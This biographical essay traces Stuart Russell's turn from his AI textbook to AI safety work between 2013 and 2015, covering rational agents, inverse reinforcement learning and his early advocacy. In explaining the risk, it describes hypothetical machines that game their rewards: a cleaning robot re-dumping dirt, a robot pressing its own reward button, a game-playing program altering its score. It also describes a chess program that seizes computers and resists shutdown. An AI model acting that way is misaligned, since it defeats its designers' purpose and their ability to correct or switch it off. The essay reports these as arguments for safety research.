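# How Stuart Russell turned from writing the standard AI textbook to founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI

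## Russell's work and his field before 2013

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 1995, which became the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). From about 2013 he focused much of his research on the danger that people will build very capable machines, give them goals that leave out something people care about, and be unable to correct the result. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley to work on the problem, and in 2019 he made his case to general readers in a book, *Human Compatible*. He now argues against the way of building machines that his textbook taught.

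Russell's interest in AI went back to his schooldays. He recalls in *Human Compatible* that at about thirteen he had a programmable calculator and wanted to make it intelligent. It held only thirty-six keystrokes, which was not enough, so he got access to a mainframe at Imperial College London and wrote a chess program on a stack of punched cards two feet high. It did not play very well. In a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said that a computing course at a nearby college had got him out of compulsory rugby, and that one of his projects there was a program that taught itself noughts and crosses. Computing was a hobby, though, and physics was his serious subject. When he finished his physics degree at Oxford, he applied to stay in theoretical physics and also applied to three American computer science departments, without noticing that their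 deadlines had passed. Stanford waived its deadline.

Russell earned a first-class degree from Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate from Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty, according to the profile *Stuart Russell* from CITRIS, a University of California research institute. By 2012 he held an endowed chair at Berkeley. He had won the National Science Foundation's Presidential Young Investigator Award in 1990, a share of the 1995 Computers and Thought Award, the main international prize for AI researchers under 35, and a national teaching prize in 2005. His research ranged from probabilistic reasoning to monitoring patients in intensive care. Very little of it concerned danger from AI, and none of his prizes were for work on that subject.

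### The agent and its score

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, ran to 932 pages. It covered logic, planning, probability, machine learning, language, vision and robotics, which had become separate specialities. In the preface to the second edition, Russell and Norvig name the intelligent agent as the theme that unites these fields. An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a delivery robot or, trivially, a thermostat. It can use vision to perceive its surroundings, planning and probability to choose actions, and learning to improve its choices.

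*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the third edition (2010), explains why the textbook organises the field this way. It sorts earlier definitions of AI into four groups: thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking logically and acting rationally. Russell and Norvig choose the last, and define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best *expected* outcome. They prefer this to the logical approach because drawing correct inferences is only one way of acting well (pulling a hand off a hot stove involves no inference), and to the human-centred approaches because rationality, unlike human behaviour, has a precise mathematical definition.

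"Best" needs a yardstick. The textbook's general term for it is the performance measure; depending on the setting, researchers also speak of a utility function or a reward function. All of them are objectives in the sense that matters here, numerical scores for how good an outcome is. Given an objective U, the rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected score:

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

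where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s* and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*. A taxi offers a simple case. The motorway takes 20 minutes four times out of five and 60 minutes otherwise, an average of 28; the side streets always take 30. If the objective is to keep the average journey short, the agent takes the motorway. If the objective is to reach a check-in desk that closes in 45 minutes, it takes the side streets, because they succeed every time and the motorway fails one time in five. Nothing about the roads or the agent's competence has changed between the two cases. Only the objective has.

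The definition does not specify where the objective comes from. Russell and Norvig credit Aristotle with an early algorithm for rational action, quoting a passage that begins "We deliberate not about ends, but about means" and gives the example of a doctor, who does not ask whether to heal, only how. In their scheme, too, a person chooses the end beforehand and the machine works out the means. Russell later named this arrangement the standard model and criticised it in the fourth edition. He and Norvig already knew that a person could choose the objective badly. Their chapter on agents describes a cleaning robot whose designer scores it by the amount of dirt it sucks up. The robot can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They advised scoring the state of the floor instead, which is sensible and treats the problem as one that a careful designer can avoid.

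### Rewards, and the limits of calculation

For many tasks nobody can write down the right action in every situation, though somebody can keep score. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that deals with such tasks. The agent is in some state (a position on a chessboard, say), takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. At first it acts more or less at random. Over many attempts it estimates how much reward tends to follow each action in each state, and it shifts towards the actions with the higher estimates. The quantity it tries to make large is the total over time,

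$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

in which γ is a number a little below 1, so that a reward far in the future counts for less than the same reward now. A chess learner might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Its opening moves earn nothing directly, but the learner comes to rate some of them highly because wins tend to follow. The designer's purpose enters the process only through the reward. If the reward is a poor stand-in for the purpose, more learning makes the agent better at the stand-in.

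Russell did criticize the ideal of the rational agent in these years, because no machine could meet it. He told Quanta Magazine that he noticed the problem during his thesis work in the 1980s. To choose the best action, an agent has to compare the possible consequences of each one, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. With two choices at each step, there are about a thousand sequences of ten steps and about a million billion sequences of fifty. Russell estimated that a human life involves roughly 20 trillion physical actions, and that one trip to give a lecture involves 1.3 billion. Even with only two options per action, the number of ways to make that trip has some 390 million digits.

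Russell wanted to know how people manage something as complex as a trip to a conference without working out every detail in advance. One method is to look a short way ahead and estimate the value of the positions found there, as a chess program does when it searches a dozen moves deep. Another is to plan in large units. A traveller decides to book a flight and then take a taxi, and doesn't think about individual steps until the airport. Russell and Eric Wefald published a book on the subject, *Do the Right Thing*, in 1991. Russell and Norvig summarize where this thinking led in "Philosophical Foundations", chapter 26 of the textbook's second edition (2003). They describe AI as the search for the best program that a given machine can run. A machine with *k* bits of storage can hold only 2^*k* different programs, so at least one must score as well as any other. Finding it may be hopeless for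 large *k*, but unlike perfect rationality, the goal is one that a real machine can reach.

Russell had revised the field's ideal by no longer requiring the agent to optimise perfectly, but "best" still meant best according to a score that somebody had supplied. In the third edition, he and Norvig also kept perfect rationality as a working hypothesis for most of the book and dealt with its limits in two chapters.

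### Working backwards from behaviour

In 1998, Russell published a short paper on what he called inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and finds the behaviour that earns the most of it. Russell and Andrew Ng, then a graduate student at Berkeley, published algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000.

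An observer who has a record of what an agent does in each state, and knows how the surroundings respond to each action, can test whether a candidate reward function is consistent with the agent's behavior. The observer calculates the total reward the agent collects by behaving as recorded, then checks in each state whether a different action would have earned more. Assuming the agent acts optimally, the observer rejects the candidate if any other action would have. For a problem with finitely many states, these checks form a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which a computer can handle easily.

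Far too many candidate rewards pass the checks. A reward of zero in every state passes them all, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does adding the same amount to each of them in a task that goes on indefinitely. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice by adding preferences of their own, for rewards that make the recorded behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin and for rewards that are small. These preferences are reasonable, but the recorded behaviour does not confirm them.

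Later researchers relaxed the assumption that the agent always does what is best for it. They assumed only that it is more likely to choose better options, and they assigned probabilities to the candidate rewards. For example, suppose a machine watches a person choose coffee or tea each morning and considers two hypotheses about what the person values. Under hypothesis A, the person values coffee at 2 and tea at 1, and under hypothesis B, these values are reversed. The person picks each drink with probability proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to its value.

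Under A, the weight of coffee is *e*², about 7.39, and the weight of tea is *e*, about 2.72. The person picks coffee with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Under B, the same calculation gives 27%. The machine starts by assigning A and B a probability of one half each. When the person picks coffee, the machine uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to multiply the odds on A by 73/27, which is exactly *e* before rounding.

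| Coffees in a row | Odds on A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95% |

The machine starts with no information, and after three mornings its estimate is close to certain. A cup of tea on the fourth would divide the odds by *e* and bring the estimate back to 88%, so one unusual morning does little harm.

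Several hypotheses can still fit the person's choices equally well. Under a hypothesis C, coffee is worth 12 and tea 11. The gap is the same as under A, so the person again picks coffee 73% of the time, and watching more mornings can't distinguish A from C. This hardly matters for pouring drinks, but it matters a lot if the machine has to decide whether to wake the person when the coffee is ready and undisturbed sleep is worth 5. Under A it should let the person sleep, and under C it should wake them. Another hypothesis that fits equally well has coffee at 4 and tea at 2, with a person who chooses more carelessly, in proportion to *e* raised to half the value. The choices alone therefore can't show whether the person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully. To find out, the machine needs other evidence or an assumption about how reliably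 people choose what they prefer.

When Russell explained the technique to Quanta Magazine in 2015, he also used coffee as an example. A household robot sees its owner get up, grind brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should learn that part of what its owner values in the morning is coffee. By then Russell was presenting the method as a way for machines to learn human values, but his motives in the 1998 and 2000 papers were different. One was scientific, to find out what rewards guide the behaviour of animals such as foraging bees. The other was practical, because a reward function for driving well is hard to write, while a good driver is fairly easy to record. Russell thus had the main technical ingredient of his later programme some fifteen years before he used it that way, which suggests that what changed around 2013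 was his view of how much was at stake.

### What the textbook had on danger

Soon after moving to Berkeley, Russell read David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young man at a conference asks a panel of eminent literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. None of them has an answer. Russell thought the leading figures in AI should be asked a similar question, "What if you succeed?" He and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" As Russell describes it, they pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. In *Defining Intelligence*, a piece for the website Edge, he remembers it as "a fairly balanced picture".

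Two passages on Russell's slides for a later lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, appear to come from that section. The first, which he put beside a retelling of the Lodge story, is a remark that intelligent computers are clearly more useful than unintelligent ones, "so why worry?" The second is about a suggestion by the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec that once humanity has created higher intelligences, its own survival may seem less important. It ends with "Something to think about, anyway." The tone is that of an author raising a large question without pursuing it. Later editions of the textbook kept the question as the final section of the final chapter.

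The second edition was more direct. In *Philosophical Foundations* Russell and Norvig list six risks of AI: people might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, lose their sense of being unique, or lose some of their privacy; no one might be accountable for what machines do; and the success of AI "might mean the end of the human race." They also state a principle that looks striking given what Russell did ten years later: if the effects of AI are more likely to be negative than positive, people in the field have a moral responsibility to redirect their research. In 2003 he and Norvig carried on with their work as if this condition were not met.

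By the third edition, the textbook gave three and a half pages to the risk that AI could end the human race, and a paragraph or two to each of the other risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, published long extracts from this discussion as *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). Russell and Norvig distinguish three ways in which an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening and retaliates. Its designers might give it the wrong utility function. For example, a system told to minimise human suffering could reason that people will always find a way to suffer, so it is best to have no people. Or the system might learn to behave in ways that nobody intended.

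Russell and Norvig call unintended learning the most serious of these risks and discuss it at greatest length. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would soon far surpass human intelligence. They also discuss "Friendly AI", a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, for AI that has a desire not to harm humans from the start and keeps it as it changes. They write that designers have to allow for flaws in their own design and for a system that goes on learning. A fixed utility function is inadequate because circumstances and moral views change. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the day, for example, would now be fighting to restore slavery. But a machine that can revise its utility function is no safer. It might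 notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it may kill humans because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

The last argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who held that even a seemingly harmless chess program could threaten society. Russell and Norvig do not spell out the reasoning, but a program whose only goal is to win at chess would win more games with more computing power and none if somebody switched it off, so a capable enough version would have a reason to seize computers and stop people from switching it off. Russell and Norvig also cite a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, about a program that takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They conclude that any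 program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if it is only meant to play chess.

The main ideas of Russell's later case were in print under his name by 2010, including the problems with badly chosen objectives and with fixed ones. It is harder to judge how far he believed them, because he wrote the pages with Norvig and the two mostly report what other people "assert" or "hypothesize". They also rank the wrong utility function, which would become the centre of Russell's argument, below self-modification. The pages had little effect on the rest of the book. The opening chapter calls the guarantee of Friendly AI "a concern", in a sentence that a forum user copied out with some excitement in *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, but it then recommends the rational agent with a given objective as the framework for the rest of the book. MIRI was still pleased, with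 reason, since by its count 1,200 universities used the textbook.

### A field with other worries

Most AI researchers of the time worried more that their systems would fail than that they would become too smart, because the field had already collapsed twice. In the late 1960s early projects in machine translation and machine learning fell short of their promises, and in 1973 a report for the British government found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had forecast. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, and withdrew their money when the programs proved inadequate for many of the jobs they had bought them for. Russell says that both times the machines "just weren't smart enough". His own AI course at Berkeley had twenty-five students in 1990.

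In the late 1990s, Russell tried to interest other AI researchers in the long-term effects of major advances by running a workshop called "The Big Picture". It left him with the impression that most people in the field did not want to think about these effects, according to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a write-up of an interview with him by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He added that other workshops on human-level AI had covered whether it was feasible but not how good or bad the consequences might be.

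About ten years after that workshop, the main American AI society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures. According to the summary Russell gave GiveWell, the panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be of present concern. Russell was recalling this while trying to persuade a funder that the subject had been neglected, and the panel's members may well have put it less flatly. As a judgement about timing, it was ordinary for 2009, before the advances in speech and image recognition that began around 2011. Russell himself did not yet think the question belonged at the centre of the field. By his own account, he became convinced of that only by 2013.

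Russell writes that around 2010, the people who thought superhuman AI might be a bad thing were mostly outside mainstream research. Most of the people his own textbook names on this subject fit that description. Yudkowsky had no university post, Omohundro had left his, and Good was a statistician. Minsky was the exception, and the textbook mentions only something he "once suggested".

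## How he changed direction, 2013–2014

Russell dates his change of mind to 2013. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that by then he thought the consequences of succeeding in AI were possibly the most important question facing humanity. Much of what he has said about those months also comes from years later. The fullest evidence from the time is GiveWell's notes from an interview with him in February 2014. They support parts of his later account and suggest that he saw the problem clearly but had very little to propose as a solution.

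### The talk in Dulwich

In November 2013, Russell writes, he gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. Most of the audience were retired people with no scientific training, so he had to leave out everything technical. It was the first time he had tried out his ideas in public. After explaining what AI was, he offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. The first four were that everyone dies in an asteroid strike, climate catastrophe or pandemic; that medicine stops ageing and everyone lives for ever; that people learn to travel faster than light and conquer the universe; and that a superior alien civilisation visits. The fifth was that people invent superintelligent AI, a machine that makes much better decisions than they do in nearly every field.

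Russell picked the last, superintelligent AI, because it would help people avoid physical catastrophes and would give them eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. He compared its arrival to that of the aliens, but said that it was much more likely and that people had some say in it. He asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had sent word that they would land in thirty to fifty years. There would be pandemonium, he said, yet the response to the prospect of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming". He told them that success would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last.

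As Russell retells it, the talk was mainly about how big an event success in AI would be and how little attention it was getting. That gave the audience a reason to take the subject seriously, but an enormous event isn't necessarily a bad one, and to call it the "last" he also needed an argument for how things would go wrong. Aliens would arrive with their own purposes, but a machine gets its purpose from the people who build it, so he had to explain how they could get it wrong. His own textbook contained the material for that argument. He was recalling the evening six years later and may have remembered it as tidier than it was, but he was certainly using its central line early on. In March 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that "the biggest event in human history" might be a good description of success in AI. His slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* use the same phrase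 and add that it is important for it not to be the last.

Around 2013, Russell also entered the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack people with no human involvement. He belonged to Human Rights Watch, and an email it sent to its Northern California Council drew him in. In an interview with Zeta Alpha, *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he calls this "kind of a strange accident". A 2023 profile in Time also dates his advocacy of a ban from that email. The danger differs from that of a machine pursuing the wrong objective, because a weapon that kills the people its owner wants dead is doing what its owner intended. Through this debate, he began arguing about AI policy in the same year that he began talking about superintelligence.

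### An adviser in Cambridge, a visitor in Paris

Russell was on sabbatical from Berkeley for at least part of this period. According to the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, he held the Chaire Blaise Pascal, a visiting post in Paris, from 2012 to 2014. He was still living there in April 2014.

In these months he also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies dangers that could wipe out humanity. The idea came from a taxi ride that the philosopher Huw Price shared with a software engineer in Copenhagen in 2011, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*. Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term money. Nine months later it was still mostly a plan, with a seed donation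 from Tallinn, a host institute at the university and a grant application that had passed two rounds of judging, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post on an online forum. The post's partial list of advisers includes Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers, but not Russell.

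CSER's *Advisory Board additions* announced that Russell and the moral philosopher Peter Singer had joined the board, and that Russell would advise its researchers on "safe trajectories for the development of advanced artificial intelligence". The date he joined is slightly unclear. The journal Science, in *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), put it in 2014, while GiveWell already listed him as a member on 28 February of that year. Both are right if he joined in January or February. On 6 May 2014, the University of Cambridge (2014) publicised a newspaper article by Russell, Hawking and two physicists, and described three of the four as members of the board.

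An advisory post requires little of a professor, and Russell's did not oblige him to change his research. But it associated him with a cause that, by his own account, had belonged mostly to people outside mainstream AI.

### The conversation with GiveWell

On 28 February 2014, while GiveWell was looking into the social implications of AI research, Russell spoke with Alexander Berger, one of its senior analysts, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. GiveWell then wrote up his main points. The notes are in GiveWell's words, but because they date from that period, they are much better evidence of his thinking then than anything he recalled later.

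Russell expected AI's effects to be large and probably positive on balance, with a very wide spread of possible outcomes. A made-up example shows why the spread matters. Suppose one technology is certain to bring a benefit of 10, and another has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 20 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 80. The second technology's average benefit is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80, which is also 10, so the averages give no reason to prefer either. The spread is a reason to ask whether research could shrink the 10% chance of harm.

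He thought the case for putting off such research had been stronger five or ten years earlier. Since then, many branches of AI had begun to advance faster, and designs for autonomous systems had improved. There was also a strong commercial incentive, since a small improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to a single company or researcher. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as happened with nuclear weapons, and thought regulation might struggle to keep up. This argument holds even if superintelligence is far off, as long as preparation is slow and nobody can start it in the middle of a race.

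Russell's colleagues avoided the subject of AI risk partly out of embarrassment. For years the people who worried about advanced machines had been science fiction writers and a fringe of the AI community, usually without strong technical credentials, and some researchers still did not take the subject seriously. Others heard any talk of risk as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Most had near-term projects that would suffer if they spent time on distant questions, and the field was large and fragmented, with no international body to set guidelines.

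Russell appealed to defensive researchers' own interests. He argued that advanced AI would bring enormous benefits, but that society would tolerate it, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, so reckless deployment would forfeit those benefits. The comparison works well for accidents that frighten the public and leave it able to react, but less well for an accident that nobody survives. He had raised that possibility in Dulwich, and it gives researchers a much simpler reason to be careful.

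Part of the conversation was about ways around the problem. Russell distinguished machines that act from machines that only judge whether statements are true, which he called theorem-provers. A superintelligent theorem-prover would still be dangerous, but mostly to the extent that people were willing to act on its answers, so the main question would be who was allowed to have one. He thought governments could police advanced AI more easily than engineered germs, because building it would take substantial infrastructure and expertise, whereas nearly anyone can splice genes into bacteria in a basic lab. In theory, a good enough theorem-prover could also examine the design of a superintelligent agent and determine whether it was safe. That would require a formal definition of "safe", and experts disagreed about whether anyone could write one.

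### Two ways of supplying an objective

That disagreement stemmed from the problem of defining value, which Russell described to GiveWell. Somebody has to tell a machine which outcomes are better than others, and he thought both of the usual methods failed.

The direct method is to write out the utility function as a formula, but nobody knows how to write one that never leads to unacceptable recommendations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, had illustrated this with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It turns the planet into paperclips because its utility function includes nothing else.

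The indirect method is to leave the formula out and train the machine by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward whenever it does something good. Russell objected that someone still has to define when the machine receives the reward. If a household robot gets a reward each time its owner presses a green button, it learns to increase the number of presses. It might do this by washing the dishes, but it might also nag the owner or press the button itself. By wiring the button to the reward, the designer has still written an objective, and the paperclip argument applies to it as it does to the formula. A year later Russell gave Quanta Magazine the extreme version, which researchers call wire-heading. A program trained to raise its score in a video game could, if it had a robot arm, open the console and alter whatever produces the score.

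Russell did not offer GiveWell a third method. He said the only readily available model for preparing an intelligent system to behave sensibly among people was raising children, a process that had evolved over a long time and was far from perfect. He called it "a very open question" whether any of it would carry over to machines. Surprisingly, GiveWell's account does not mention inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had introduced sixteen years earlier. GiveWell may have left out a remark about it, but the simplest reading is that he did not yet think of the technique as a way of giving machines good objectives.

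He did have a plan for getting other people to work on the problem. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks rigorously. He proposed to bring about a dozen researchers together for a retreat of one or two weeks. They would then need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results from it before it made sense to ask public funders, such as the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the American military's research agency, to support a full programme. Money from either before the framework existed was possible but unlikely. The plan also addressed his colleagues' reluctance, since researchers are more likely to give time to a subject that offers solvable problems. He recommended that GiveWell talk to Bostrom and three established AI researchers (Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, Bart Selman at Cornell and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College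 London).

### The métro and the foreign ministry

According to a 2020 article in Quanta Magazine, Russell joined a choir as a tenor while he was in Paris. He did not think himself much of a musician, so he learned his part on the métro on the way to rehearsals. One day in 2014 he was listening to *Agnus Dei*, Samuel Barber's choral arrangement of his own *Adagio for Strings*. "It just sprang into my mind", he recalled, that what matters, and therefore the purpose of AI, was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". On this view, a machine's goal should be to improve people's lives, not to make paperclips or keep people watching videos. That left him with the question of how a machine would know what improved their lives.

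He found an answer a few months later, at a meeting about the governance of AI at the German foreign ministry, where he and Bostrom discussed inverse reinforcement learning. "That was where the two things came together," Russell said. A machine that does not know what people want can learn it by treating their behaviour as evidence. This fills the gap in what he had told GiveWell, because nobody has to write the formula or decide when to hand out the reward. The objective already exists in people, and the machine has to find out what it is. In 2015 he and his students began to turn the idea into a formal model.

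On the métro Russell was thinking about the quality of people's experience, but inverse reinforcement learning starts from what people choose, and people often choose things that make their lives worse. If someone stays up too late watching television, a machine that infers their objective from their choices may conclude that they value the lost sleep less than the last three episodes. By the time of *Human Compatible* Russell had settled on preferences, and his principles for beneficial machines do not mention experience. The word "aggregate" also implies adding up the good of different people, and a method for interpreting one person's behaviour does not address how to do that.

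The accounts also differ about what came to him on the train. In the 2020 version, he thought of the purpose on the métro, and the idea that an uncertain machine could learn that purpose came to him in Germany. In *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article that draws on a conversation with Russell in the autumn of 2022, he describes uncertainty as part of the Paris insight, and says a key element was realising that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. He may have merged two moments, as people do with stories they have often told. The later version also fits better with the theory he had developed since, which is a reason to trust it less as a record of what happened.

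The same article sets the métro journey on a winter evening in 2014, which could mean the start of the year or December. The start of the year fits better because Russell's chair in Paris ended in 2014, and the meeting in Germany came a few months after the journey, yet by March 2015 he was already presenting inverse reinforcement learning to Quanta Magazine as one answer to the problem of values. If so, the journey took place within weeks of the GiveWell conversation, either before or after it. The table shows how long after each event someone recorded it.

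| Event | Likely date | Earliest account used here |
|---|---|---|
| Talk in Dulwich | November 2013 | Russell, 2019 |
| Post at CSER | By 28 February 2014 | GiveWell, 2014 |
| Interview with GiveWell | 28 February 2014 | GiveWell, 2014 |
| Idea on the métro | Early 2014 | Quanta Magazine, 2020 |
| Talk with Bostrom in Germany | Mid to late 2014 | Quanta Magazine, 2020 |

### Why then

Russell's long-standing worry about the subject is the easiest explanation to document, because it appears in every edition of his textbook from 1995 on. It explains what he said in 2013 much better than why he said it then. He had been asking "What if we succeed?" for almost twenty years while working on other things, so something must have made the question more pressing.

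In February 2014, Russell gave faster progress in AI as his reason for changing direction, and this explanation has the best support. He was talking to a possible funder, which gave him an incentive to stress urgency, but he later said the same thing to audiences with no money to give. The particular advance that people usually mention is harder to fit into this account. DQN, a program built by the London company DeepMind, learned to play Atari video games from only the picture on the screen and the instruction to raise the score. It had no built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets, or left and right, yet within hours it was playing better than people. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell told Quanta Magazine in 2015. For someone with his concerns, DQN was also an uncomfortable demonstration of how little a designer now had to supply apart from the objective.

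However, DeepMind first described the program in December 2013, a few weeks after the Dulwich talk, and GiveWell's notes refer only to progress in many areas of AI, so the Atari result cannot have convinced him in 2013. It may well have strengthened his conviction, but in the 2015 interview he pointed out that DQN failed at games that need long chains of steps, such as fetching a key to unlock a door, because it could not treat "unlock the door" as a single action. He thought there were two or three such gaps, and that if researchers closed them all, it was not clear that any major obstacle to human-level AI would remain.

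Bostrom's influence is easy to overstate. His book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, after the Dulwich talk and the GiveWell interview. Russell already knew Bostrom's paperclip argument, published in 2003, but the 2010 edition of the textbook included Steve Omohundro's dangerous chess program and Marvin Minsky's machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis, which make much the same point. When Russell set out the case in an online essay in late 2014, he still credited Omohundro, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

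Between 2010 and 2014, the order of Russell's worries changed. The textbook had treated the wrong utility function as a lesser danger than a machine that learns unintended behavior. In the GiveWell notes, defining value is first in the list of challenges, and by March 2015 Russell was calling it the basis of the most convincing argument for concern, with Bostrom's paperclips as his example. He said then that the community had refined its arguments over the previous few years. Bostrom was a large part of that community, and he probably contributed by helping Russell see which of several old dangers was the central one, and later through the conversation that gave Russell a way to address it.

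The only evidence that the sabbatical contributed to Russell's change of direction is its timing. The change came during the two years he held the Paris chair, when he was closer to London, Cambridge and Germany than a Berkeley professor usually is and presumably had fewer students to see. The leave cannot have caused his worry, but he was on the métro listening to Barber only because he had moved to Paris and found a choir.

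## The public case for concern, 2014–2015

Russell was still in Paris in the spring of 2014 when Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked him to help write a newspaper article. The two had never met. Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, had just founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. According to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), about thirty students, professors and others met at his house on 15 March and agreed that the institute's first major goal should be to make AI safety a mainstream research subject. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, suggested starting with an opinion piece, and Tegmark recruited Russell and Stephen Hawking as co-authors.

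### The article with Hawking

The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the article. Tegmark put it on his Huffington Post blog in April, and the site's founder, Arianna Huffington, gave it the top spot on the front page. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran it on 1 May under a headline that began with "Stephen Hawking" and left out the other three authors. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, as an occasion to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

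They ordered the dangers from nearest to most distant. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation. Further ahead, no physical law prevents people from building a machine that computes better than a brain, and such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design, as I. J. Good had argued in 1965. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can control it.

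Two lines in the article match Russell's later account of his Dulwich talk. One is that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. The other is that people would not react so calmly to a message from aliens announcing their arrival in a few decades. The article came out only about five months after the talk, so it is good evidence that he did not invent these lines in hindsight. But it contains almost nothing about how things would go wrong. It describes machines that outwit financial markets and manipulate leaders, but does not explain why a machine would do these things. Russell had told GiveWell in February that the central difficulty was defining value, but the newspaper article does not mention this.

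The authors also complained that little serious research on the subject took place outside four non-profits: CSER, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Three of them, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, sat on CSER's advisory board, and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper's note on the authors listed their professorships and prizes but did not mention these connections. The complaint was probably still accurate, but the people making it were trying to build up the organisations they named.

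Tegmark believes the article set off a wave of press coverage that lasted the rest of the year and that Elon Musk and Bill Gates joined. But he is judging his own campaign, and there were other influences that year. Musk's best-known message on the subject that summer, on 2 August, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. For Russell, the more important result may have been getting to know Tegmark, whom he met in a Paris café in June. He told Tegmark that progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level machines were a real possibility this century, and that the open questions were so hard that work had to start now for the answers to be ready in time. He had given GiveWell the same reason four months earlier.

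### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell supplied the missing argument in November 2014 with "Of Myths and Moonshine", his contribution to a discussion on the website Edge titled "The Myth of AI". Several well-known scientists and writers played down the danger in that discussion, and Russell's piece arrived after most of the others. It opens with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on 12 September 1933, one day after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

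Russell used the story to argue that concern about AI doesn't require proof that it will end the world, only a convincing argument that the possibility is "more-than-infinitesimal". Taken literally, that is too weak a standard, because a great many possible disasters meet it. He and two co-authors soon put the point better by comparing safety research to home insurance. If a house worth £300,000 has a one in 500 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is £600, which justifies a premium of about £600 but not £50,000. By this reasoning, a modest probability of disaster justifies a modest research budget. Russell was asking for little more than that. He wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him "both infeasible and misdirected".

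The argument starts from the claim that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious or evil. It only needs to make high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of the outcome and the utility function presumably comes from a human designer. That is the textbook's definition of a rational agent, so AI researchers could hardly object to the starting point.

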